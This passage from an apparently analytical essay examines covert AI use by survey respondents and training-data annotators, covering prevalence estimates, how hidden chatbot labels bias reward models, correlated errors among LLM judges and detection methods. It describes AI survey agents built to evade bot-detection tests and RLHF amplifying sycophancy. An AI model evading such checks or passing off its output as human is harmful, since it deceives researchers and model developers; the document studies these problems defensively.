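| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk (through CloudResearch) | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

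The samples are small. Prolific's 6.0% is 12 people and is not significantly higher than the in-person rate. Mechanical Turk's figure is far too high to be chance, but the platform matters less than it used to because it announced that it would stop taking new customers at the end of July 2026.

A failed test doesn't prove that an agent took the survey. A research assistant ran the sessions for people tested in person, while people at home could look things up or paste in text, and either might make them fail a test. But someone who answers most questions honestly and consults a chatbot on a few could pass all five. So the last column probably overstates full delegation, and it is a poor measure of AI assistance.

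The flagged responses changed a finding, whoever gave them. The survey's last question was how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Mechanical Turk respondents rated it 2.33 on average, compared with 0.86 for in-person respondents. With the flagged responses removed, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

The platforms with low rates could still be full of agents that evade detection. To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build such agents. The tests caught six of them every time, but the designers of those six knew nothing about the survey's contents. Another designer knew the tests fully and could practise on them. The tests never caught that designer's finished agent, although the designer did not try to get past reCAPTCHA. The agent took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that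 people finished in 8.2, and it cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Someone who wanted to distort a political poll might accept that loss, which Westwood also worries about.

In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked specifically for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. They flagged 11 to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% on any other platform. Platforms differed much more in how carefully real people answered, which they consider the bigger problem.

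These are the same Gordon and Rothschild, and Prolific paid for the study and built its detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that in a trial the tool caught all 125 surveys that AI agents completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people completed. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, pointed out that nobody outside Prolific can check this because the company has not made the tool available. Even with no errors among 124 people's surveys, the tool's false positive rate could be about 2%. If so, when it flags 1% of participants, all of them might be real people.

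The flagged responses on Mechanical Turk were also inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When Gordon and colleagues had three chatbots take the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the flagged responses probably came from the crude scripted bots that have been a problem in online surveys for decades. If so, LLM agents were rare even on Mechanical Turk.

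Despite the conflict of interest, I expect the broad pattern is right, because Zhang and colleagues, who all work at universities, also found the lowest rate on Prolific and by far the highest on Mechanical Turk.

*Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey with no vetting at all. Its organisers advertised it through social media and professional groups in September 2025 and expected about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

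### What workers' chat histories show

All of these estimates depend on guessing from a response whether a person or an AI produced it. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) looked at AI use directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They asked people who had donated their ChatGPT histories for an earlier study to share their Prolific records too. For 408 workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, they could then check whether the worker had a conversation with ChatGPT while a study was open. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

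In 12,564 cases, the worker sent ChatGPT a message during the study. Many of those messages were unrelated to the study, so the researchers had an LLM read the conversations and identify those in which ChatGPT supplied at least part of an answer. The LLM identified 7,100, or 1.00% of all submissions. One of the researchers labelled a random 100 of the 12,564 cases by hand and agreed with the LLM on 88.

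The 21 heaviest users, about 5% of the workers, made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Without them, the rate would have been 0.40%. The researchers found no increase over the three years, even though the models improved greatly.

The help extended beyond writing. About 53% of the assisted submissions included AI help with a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer, and 55% included help with something subjective or personal, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. Annotators give these kinds of answers when they compare two chatbot replies, and the answer itself gives a detector almost nothing to examine.

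The 1% could be too low. Three quarters of these workers also used another chatbot more than once a month, and the researchers didn't have those histories. Conversations that workers deleted before donating their histories would presumably be missing too. Still, a great many conversations would have to be missing to raise the rate much. If other chatbots gave three times as much help as ChatGPT did, the rate would be about 4%. People willing to share their chat histories may also be unusually honest, although workers who refused to share their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. For Prolific as a whole, the 1% could be too high, since Sehgal and colleagues studied only regular ChatGPT users, who made up about 63% of workers in a separate survey.

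### How the figures fit together

Although only 1% of submissions were AI-assisted, 68% of the workers in the same study had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once. Both figures are possible because the workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each. If every worker had used ChatGPT on a random 1% of their submissions, practically all of them would have used it at least once. The figure is only 68% because use was so concentrated. The 21 heaviest users used ChatGPT about 217 times each, while the other 258 or so users did so about 10 times each, over as much as three years.

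The 33 to 46% on Mechanical Turk is also a share of workers, but on one task, which nearly all of them did only once. It is compatible with a low overall rate if such tasks are a small part of what people do. If 20 of every 1,000 submissions were tedious writing tasks, and workers used AI on 35% of those and 0.3% of the rest, about 10 submissions in 1,000, or 1%, would be AI-assisted. These proportions are invented, but Sehgal and colleagues did find more AI use on longer and better-paid submissions.

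Workers' own reports of AI use are harder to reconcile. In July 2026, Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, without selecting them by AI use, and 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help with a study. The researchers suspected that some would not admit it, so they also ran a list experiment. Some workers saw three harmless statements, others saw the same three plus one about using AI, and everyone reported only how many were true. The difference between the two groups' averages, which estimates the share who had used AI without revealing any individual's answer, was 14%, not significantly different from 11%.

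If 63% of workers use ChatGPT weekly and 68% of those have used it on a study, then at least 43% of all workers should have said yes. Embarrassment can't explain much of the gap, given the list experiment. The chat donors may have been more active than the average worker, and someone who asked ChatGPT a single question across a thousand studies could easily forget it. In an earlier Prolific survey, which Westwood cites, 34% said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Self-reports seem to depend heavily on what the question brings to mind, and they are a poor guide to how much of the data involved AI.

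### What a worker stands to gain

For a worker who cares only about money, using AI pays when

v × t > p × L

where v is the value of an hour of the worker's time, t is the number of hours AI saves, p is the added chance of getting caught, and L is what the worker would lose.

Workers on survey platforms lose almost no pay for using AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases where the instructions clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision had been made, the worker was paid every time. Checking the quality of the work may not help either, because AI work can score higher. In the Prolific summarising study, Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries their detector labelled as AI kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, while those it labelled as human kept 31%.

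Honesty must partly explain why the rate is only 1%. Another reason is that on most survey questions the time saved, t, is zero or negative, because copying a question into a chatbot takes longer than clicking an answer. The summarising task, by contrast, took about four minutes. If ChatGPT saves three of them, a worker who earns $15 an hour gains time worth 75 cents on a $1 task.

An agent that takes whole surveys changes this, since it saves time on every question. Westwood estimated that running one costs about 5 cents for a survey that pays $1.50, a profit of about 97%. The agent that got past Zhang and colleagues' tests lost more than $5 each time. The difference is largely the cost of avoiding detection. When Zhang and colleagues gave commercial agents an improved version of Westwood's instructions and let them run on their own, the tests caught all of them. A cheap agent is therefore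 profitable only where nobody checks how it types. For the undetected agent to break even, running costs would have to fall about sixfold, and its owner would still need accounts for it to use.

### The people who train commercial models

Training work differs from surveys in ways that affect both sides of the formula. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which contractors read a real user's conversation with ChatGPT, summarise what the user wanted, then rate and critique a set of possible replies. The summary and the critique are much like the task that a third of crowd workers used an LLM to do in 2023.

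In the later report on dismissals, Cox spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Cox also obtained instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work. Reviewers must not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation, or AI-text detectors, which the instructions describe as unreliable. They look for signs such as repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work, but must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They must not tell suspected workers which signs they noticed, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

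The ban on detectors seems outdated for long passages written entirely by AI, though it makes more sense for short comments that someone may have polished with a chatbot. The reviewers probably see enough AI writing to get good at recognising it, but they may rarely find out when they are wrong. One contractor told Cox that colleagues often post examples in a chat channel to ask whether they are AI, and that other contractors usually say yes.

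Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers. A Mercor spokesperson said its contracts strictly prohibit using LLMs to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. This is useful confirmation that the problem exists, because Mercor has reason to play it down, but the spokesperson gave no numbers.

An older case involves Scale AI, another supplier of training data. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an *Inc.* magazine report, based on internal documents, about a Scale programme that was supposed to have experts train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said many of the spammers still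 got paid, and a former manager said there were no background checks. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through a detector called ZeroGPT. Scale disputed the story and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

This evidence is thin because it rests on a few anonymous contractors and two sets of leaked documents, and nobody gives the share of tasks that involved AI. Dismissals are a poor substitute for that figure, because they leave out workers who used AI without being caught and may include people who did nothing wrong. The Scale documents count AI text together with gibberish, and the spam they describe dates from more than two years ago. People can also produce bad labels without AI. A fourth contractor told Cox about choosing answers at random, or deliberately picking the worst one, to sabotage the models.

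The 1% from Prolific is a poor substitute for the missing figure, because AI could save far more time on training tasks, which can take hours and often call for long written answers. The Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) follows a writer who joined a Mercor project after seeing an advert for work at $45 an hour or more. Several hundred people were writing sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. If AI saved two hours on such a task, that would be worth $90 to someone paid $45 an hour, compared with 75 cents for the summary.

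The risks of using AI are greater too. The writer had to pass a background check and install monitoring software, and other workers reviewed what she submitted. Someone who expects to earn another $5,000 from a job like this would lose money on average by using AI to save $90 if the chance of getting caught were above 1.8%. But the threat of dismissal deters people only if the job is likely to last. The writer's project stopped two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. If she had expected to earn only another $500, the chance of getting caught would have had to be above 18% for her to lose money on average by saving the same $90.

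So AI use could be much less common among these contractors than on Prolific, or many times more common, and a reviewer who doesn't know which can't judge how likely a suspicion is to be right.

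## What AI labels passed off as human do to training

Annotators who click at random and annotators who secretly copy a chatbot both fill the data with labels that are not human judgements. The chatbot's labels will usually be more accurate, but they can do more damage, because random mistakes are spread evenly across the questions and partly cancel out, while a chatbot tends to make its mistakes on the same questions every time.

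### A worked example

Read in reverse, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the labels on a pair of answers into a difference in reward. If a share p of the labels favours the better answer, a reward model that fits those labels exactly scores the better answer higher by

reward gap = log(p / (1 − p))

where log is the natural logarithm. When p is below 50% the gap is negative, and training favours the worse answer.

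Suppose people pick the better answer 75% of the time on every pair, which gives a gap of 1.10. A chatbot is always right on 90% of pairs and always wrong on the other 10%, perhaps because the worse answer in those pairs is a fluent explanation with a mistake in the middle. Call that tenth its blind spot. Now suppose 30% of the labels secretly come from this chatbot. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real share for commercial training data.)

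In the blind spot, only the people's labels favour the better answer, so p falls to 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 and the gap to 0.10. If the chatbot supplied more than a third of the labels, p would drop below 50% and the reward model would score the worse answer higher. If the 30% were random clicks instead, half of them would be right, so p would be 0.675 and the gap 0.73. Random labels move p towards 50% but never past it, so they can't reverse a preference.

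| | All human | 30% from the chatbot | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring the better answer, ordinary pairs | 75% | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| Labels favouring the better answer, blind spot | 75% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| Reward gap in the blind spot | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy over all pairs | 75% | 79.5% | 67.5% |
| Chance that two labels on a pair agree | 62.5% | 69% | 56% |

Developers usually check the measures in the last two rows, and both improve when the chatbot's labels are added. A developer would notice the annotator who clicks at random but be pleased with the one who uses a chatbot.

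Inspecting individual pairs might not reveal the problem, because a 52.5 to 47.5 split looks like a close call between two decent answers, and close calls are common in preference data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, are noisy, and notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

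Experiments support the claim that careless labels do limited harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels stayed competitive with one trained on the original labels. A systematic shift in the ratings also did little harm. This is consistent with the worked example, because a shift that applies to all answers leaves most of them in the same order, whereas the chatbot in the example reverses the order of particular pairs.

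The example simplifies how a reward model learns. A real one learns which features of answers tend to win, rather than fitting each pair separately, so if the chatbot's mistakes had nothing in common, the other 90% of pairs would largely outweigh them. The damage is worst when the mistakes follow a pattern, such as favouring long answers, a well-known bias of LLM judges.

### How training magnifies the error

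Developers then train the LLM against the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, in the ideal case this training multiplies the odds of the model writing one answer rather than another by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Since the gap is the logarithm of the odds in the labels, this factor equals the labels' odds raised to the power 1/λ.

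Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either answer in a blind-spot pair, and λ is 0.2, so training raises the odds in the labels to the fifth power. When humans write all the labels, the odds favour the better answer by 3 to 1. Training raises them to 243 to 1, so the trained model writes the better answer 99.6% of the time. When the chatbot writes 30% of the labels, the trained model writes the better answer 62% of the time. When the chatbot writes 40%, 45% of the labels favour the better answer, and the trained model writes it 27% of the time.

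Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied the same mechanism with a human bias. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, and one likely cause is that annotators reward agreement. For questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, the researchers collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30 to 40% of the prompts.

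They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Stronger optimisation therefore made the model better or worse depending on how the labels had biased the reward. Hidden AI labels didn't cause the bias in this experiment, but the mechanism doesn't depend on who made the mistake.

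### Do different chatbots make different mistakes?

In the worked example, every dishonest annotator uses the same chatbot. If they used different chatbots with unrelated mistakes, the errors would behave more like noise, but chatbots share many of their mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 LLMs to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models and harder-to-guess questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

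Measuring this properly takes some care, because two good models will agree often just by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to correct for that:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each draws its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and every question has k options, then

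chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

The first term covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both choose the same wrong option. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, and fully confident in every answer, would agree on about 65% of questions by chance. If they agree on 80%, their CAPA is about 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and the maximum is 1.

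Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more capable models had higher CAPA, meaning their mistakes were more alike. The researchers could measure this correlation only on multiple-choice questions. They don't know what causes it, though harder questions explained little of it.

Two studies from 2026 tested what this does to panels of AI judges. Both used a standard formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth:

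effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. With ρ at 0.39, the nine votes were worth 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, against about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. "Wrong" here means that they disagreed with the majority of 100 people. Kohli estimated that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of tasks, although this assumes that the annotators are interchangeable.

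Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) used a task closer to annotation, choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on average, much like the chatbot in the worked example. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so these three leading models, from three different companies, provided only as much information as about 1.4 independent judges. Weaker open models made more mistakes but shared fewer of them with one another, and very few with the leading models. The pattern may extend beyond LLMs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a different kind of grading model shared LLM judges' errors, and that the two agreed with each other more than with human labels.

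A correlation of 0.56 is well short of 1, so the harm in the worked example would be smaller if the labels came from different chatbots. When one such model is wrong about a pair, another is wrong about it roughly 60% of the time. If the hidden 30% of labels came from chatbots that erred on a pair at that rate, p would be about 0.645. That is better than the 0.525 from a single chatbot but still slightly worse than the 0.675 from random clicking.

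### Do chatbots favour their own answers?

Self-preference bias would make AI labels passed off as human even worse when annotators use a version of the model being trained, but recent tests suggest that earlier studies exaggerated this bias.

A judge might prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a separate estimate of the answer's quality, and counts only the excess as bias. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found that a model that couldn't solve a question may also be unable to recognise the right solution, so it will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by mistake. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge voted for the replacement just as often.

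Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. The rest was concentrated in larger models and certain tasks. For example, on a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, about 19 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no correct answer and found that self-preference disappeared when the judge didn't know whose work it was scoring. The judge gave work a higher score when told it was its own and a lower score when told it was someone else's, whether or not this was true. An annotator who pastes two anonymous answers into a chatbot gives it no such labels, so strict self-preference probably has little effect on which answer the annotator picks.

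There is better evidence that judges favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine LLMs mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The marks correlated with the similarity between judge and model, at 0.84 on average. That figure partly reflects accuracy, since good models both resemble good judges and deserve high marks. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, compared with 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

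Shared errors can explain this without self-recognition. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct, whichever model gives it, and a similar model is more likely to give it. Kim and colleagues found that, as a result, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. If an annotator's chatbot is weaker than the model in training, some of its labels will penalise that model for correct answers.

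Training can also make a model resemble its judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges favour models trained on text from the judge itself or from a related model. If annotators use the same chatbot to write example answers and later to compare answers, the comparisons will tend to reward what the model learned from the examples.

### Traits that pass through the labels

Labels may also pass on things that have nothing to do with the answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a small LLM write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the same model, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as the judge. For each prompt, the winner was the sequence that these instructions had made most probable for the judge, and the loser was the one they had made least probable. Training on these labels made the first model more likely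 to name the judge's animal as its favourite, even though the data contained only numbers and preferences. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, got a similar result by using a judge's scores directly as the reward. They found statistically significant transfer in 17 of 48 set-ups. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, far too little for most users to notice. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

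This route is therefore a minor worry for most hidden labels, and neither experiment tested the ordinary verdicts a chatbot gives on answers pasted into it. It is more of a concern when an annotator who trains a company's next model consults its current one, because the two may be closely related. Kim and Choi also found that undesirable dispositions, such as rudeness, could transfer in the same way.

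### Losing disagreement

This section has so far assumed that one answer in each pair is better. On many questions, people simply prefer different answers, and AI labels passed off as human can distort the data on those questions even if no single label is wrong.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer to a question about a family quarrel and 40% prefer a gentle one, while a chatbot always picks the blunt one. If the chatbot supplies 30% of the labels, the recorded split becomes 72 to 28. The blunt answer still has the majority, and the data look cleaner because agreement between annotators rises from 52% to about 60%. But the gentle answer's share has fallen by almost a third. If the chatbot had always picked the gentle answer, the blunt one would have received only 42% of the labels and lost its majority.

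Training narrows the range of answers further. With the same penalty as before, a model trained on honest labels would write the gentle answer about 12% of the time, even though 40% of people prefer it. With the chatbot's labels, it would do so less than 1% of the time. Training on human feedback therefore reduces variety even when the labels are honest, and hidden AI labels reduce it further.

Different chatbots often pick the same side of a dispute, though that side varies from one dispute to the next. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that LLMs' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. In the summarising experiments on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues found that workers who used an LLM produced more similar summaries, and warned that this similarity could harm later models trained on such data.

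The human opinions that these AI labels replace were already unrepresentative. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes earlier research showing that language datasets and models agree best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. A developer who knows who its annotators are can try to correct for this by recruiting people from other groups. If the new recruits use the same chatbot as the old ones, their different backgrounds will have little effect on the labels.

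### Model collapse

People often describe the long-run danger as model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. The best-known paper on it is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). As *Context Collapse* (2026) explains, the paper distinguishes an early stage, when models lose rare cases, from a late stage, when their output becomes narrow and stops resembling the original data.

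A simple calculation shows the early stage. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 uses a certain dialect, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them uses the dialect, in which case the successor can't learn it or pass it on. More common features survive longer, but any generation can lose them, and later generations can't recover them.

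The calculation assumes that each generation trains only on the previous model's output, and the main reply to Shumailov and colleagues is that developers needn't train models this way. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves for simple linear models that error grows without limit if each generation's synthetic data replace the old data, but stays below a fairly small constant if they are added to everything collected before. The accumulated data must include real data, because accumulating only synthetic data slows the growth of the error without stopping it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise proves that collapse is unavoidable under full replacement, however large each generation's sample, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

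*Context Collapse* reports a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with the more hopeful result, which uses "collapse" to mean that error grows forever, while the proof uses it to mean that error stops falling. *Position* (2025), a paper about these competing definitions, adds that keeping a fixed proportion of real data is enough to prevent some kinds of collapse, but the proofs don't show that collapse must follow when the proportion shrinks.

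It is therefore well established that repeatedly replacing human data with a model's own output ruins the model, but not that ordinary mixtures do so or that any commercial model has collapsed. Most of this research also concerns text that a model learns to imitate. Annotators add AI text to that material when they secretly use AI to write example answers, and there is evidence that such text does gradual harm. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites a study in which training on synthetic text reduced variety in vocabulary, grammar and meaning over successive generations. An annotator's click affects the model through the reward and gives it no text to imitate, so the worked example is a better guide to the click's effects than the collapse papers are.

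AI labels passed off as human weaken the remedy of keeping old human data, which works only if the data are human. One countermeasure in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), bringing real data back into each round of training, has the same requirement. *SynthSentry* (2026) proposes a way to detect synthetic text in training data and points out that earlier studies describe how collapse unfolds but offer no procedure for judging a collection of unknown origin.

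### The case for AI labels

A good objection is that AI labels may be better than the human labels they replace. In the worked example, the chatbot is right 90% of the time and people are right 75% of the time, so the obvious response is to stop using human annotators. Many developers have done roughly that by openly using AI feedback. If AI labels are good enough to buy, an annotator who secretly supplies them may be overcharging the developer but is hardly harming the model.

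The evidence for AI labels is strong. The leading AI judges that Hossain and colleagues tested chose the better response about 92% of the time on one benchmark, but only 71% of the time on a safety benchmark. A model trained on AI labels can even become more accurate than the models that produced them. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had specialised in the task. Training raised the larger models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' average of 79.2%. Human labels also have systematic errors, and Shapira and colleagues see their findings on sycophancy as an argument for feedback that doesn't come from people.

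The objection holds for some work. A hidden AI label does little harm if a program can check the answer, if the developer has already tested the chatbot's judgement, if the chatbot's mistakes are rare and scattered, or if human annotators would have made the same mistakes. A developer who already trains mostly on one chatbot's labels won't lose much when a few more arrive under human names. The objection doesn't hold where the label matters because a person gave it, as when developers want to know what the public prefers.

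AI labels also lose much of their value when the developer doesn't know that they are AI labels. Disclosure alone would not be enough, because if the chatbot openly supplied every label in the worked example, the reward model would be wrong throughout the blind spot. But a developer who knew the source could look for the blind spot, send those pairs to people, and use the chatbot for the rest. Accuracy would then be 97.5%, compared with 79.5% for the hidden mixture. The developer could also choose a labeller whose mistakes differ from those of the model being trained. Models gained more from such supervisors in the experiment by Goel and colleagues, but a developer can't select for that difference without knowing which chatbot the annotators used.

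With a hidden source, the labels can't reveal what went wrong. Suppose 52.5% of the labels on a pair favour one answer. That could mean that people are almost evenly divided, or that 75% of them favour it and a chatbot that picked the other answer supplied 30% of the labels. If the developer knows the chatbot's share, f, and that it always picks the other answer, the human figure is easy to recover:

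human share = recorded share / (1 − f) = 0.525 / 0.7 = 0.75

Without that knowledge, both explanations fit the data equally well, however many labels the developer buys.

The most serious damage may be to the checks on AI feedback. To find out where an AI judge goes wrong, developers compare its labels with a sample of human labels. Methods for learning from unreliable feedback, such as *CleanRM* (2026), also need a few clean labels. With honest annotators, the chatbot in the worked example would agree with the human sample on 75% of ordinary pairs but only 25% of pairs in its blind spot, so the developer could clearly see the problem. If 30% of the sample secretly came from the same chatbot, agreement in the blind spot would rise to 47.5%, and overall agreement would rise from 70% to 79%. The developer would overestimate the chatbot as a judge and have more reason to replace the remaining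 people with it.

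## How hidden AI use by annotators is found and deterred

When labels contain no prose, the people paying for them can look for hidden AI use by comparing workers' answers with a chatbot's or by recording what workers do on the page. Both methods can identify people who hand most of their work to AI, but neither can prove whether AI was used in a particular case. Asking workers not to use AI, or making it harder to use, reduces AI use but doesn't eliminate it.

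### Comparing workers with a chatbot

*Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect copied chatbot answers by looking for agreement between workers that the chatbot's answers can't explain. The method is a form of peer prediction, which scores people by how their answers relate to other people's when nobody knows the correct answers. Counting how often a worker agrees with the chatbot doesn't work, since a good annotator and a good chatbot will often agree by both being right.

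The requester, meaning whoever commissioned the labels, has an LLM answer the questions and calls its answer to each one Z. The requester then sorts the questions by Z, so that in a yes-or-no task the questions the LLM answered "yes" (1) form one group and those it answered "no" (0) form another. For each question a worker answered, the requester picks a peer who answered it too and adds a point if the two agree. The requester then takes the peer's answer to a different question in the same group and subtracts a point if it matches the worker's answer. The average over all the questions is the worker's score:

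score = agreement on the same question − agreement across different questions with the same Z

For example, suppose that on the questions where Z = 1, two honest people both answer 1 on 60%, both answer 0 on 20%, and disagree on the other 20%. They agree 80% of the time. Each answers 1 on 70% of the questions, so their answers to two different questions match 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Their score is 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22.

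A worker who copies Z answers 1 on every question in this group. An honest peer answers 1 on 70% of them, so their answers match 70% of the time, whether compared on the same question or on different ones, and the copier scores 0. Two copiers also score 0, because their answers always match, even on different questions.

Sorting by Z is what defeats the copiers. Suppose the LLM answers 1 on half the questions, and people's answers when Z = 0 are the mirror image of their answers when Z = 1. Without sorting, answers to different questions match only 50% of the time, and two copiers outscore two honest people:

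| Pair of workers | Score without sorting | Score with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| One honest, one copying the LLM | 0.20 | 0 |
| Both copying the LLM | 0.50 | 0 |

The strongest guarantee Zhang and colleagues prove is that almost no form of cheating can beat honesty. The proof assumes that, once the requester knows Z, a cheater's AI answer contains almost no further information about the right answer or about other cheaters' AI answers. They tested this assumption and found it false. Even when the same LLM answers the same questions three times, the first two sets of answers share information that the third doesn't account for.

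A weaker condition is enough to protect against workers who simply copy or guess on some or all of the questions. After the requester accounts for Z, honest people's answers must have more in common with each other than AI answers have with people's answers or with other AI answers. This condition held in almost every test in which the requester and the cheaters used the same model.

### How well the method works

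No real dataset records who cheated, so Zhang and colleagues simulated cheating. They treated the workers in existing datasets as honest, then randomly chose some to replace with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of workers were replaced with ones who copied an LLM's answers, up to 20% with ones who answered at random, and up to 20% with ones who gave the dataset's most common answer nine times out of ten. The dataset closest to an annotator's job had 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot answers, with about 180 questions per worker. Its workers came from Prolific, so a few of those treated as honest may have used AI.

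The researchers measured success by the chance that a random honest worker outscores a random cheater, the AUROC used earlier for detectors. With GPT-4 as the copied model, the method reached 0.85 on the chatbot comparisons, compared with 0.70 for the best older methods. It was also steadier across simulations. In the worst tenth, it scored 0.77 or less, while those older methods scored 0.45 or less, which is worse than guessing.

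This was the method's best result. Its lead was only 0.01 to 0.02 when workers labelled social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. On the chatbot comparisons, a 1979 method that estimates each worker's error rate did better when the cheaters used GPT-3.5 (0.96 against 0.91) or a small model called Phi (0.97 against 0.93).

The older methods probably did well there because weak models give odd answers, so a worker who copies them looks like a bad worker. GPT-4's answers looked like good work. Before the researchers accounted for Z, its answers had more in common with people's than two experts' answers had with each other. This suggests that the new method should be most useful against strong models, although the strongest one tested was GPT-4, from 2023. If models become much better than people, what people's answers still have in common after accounting for Z may be mostly mistakes,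 which the method would then reward.

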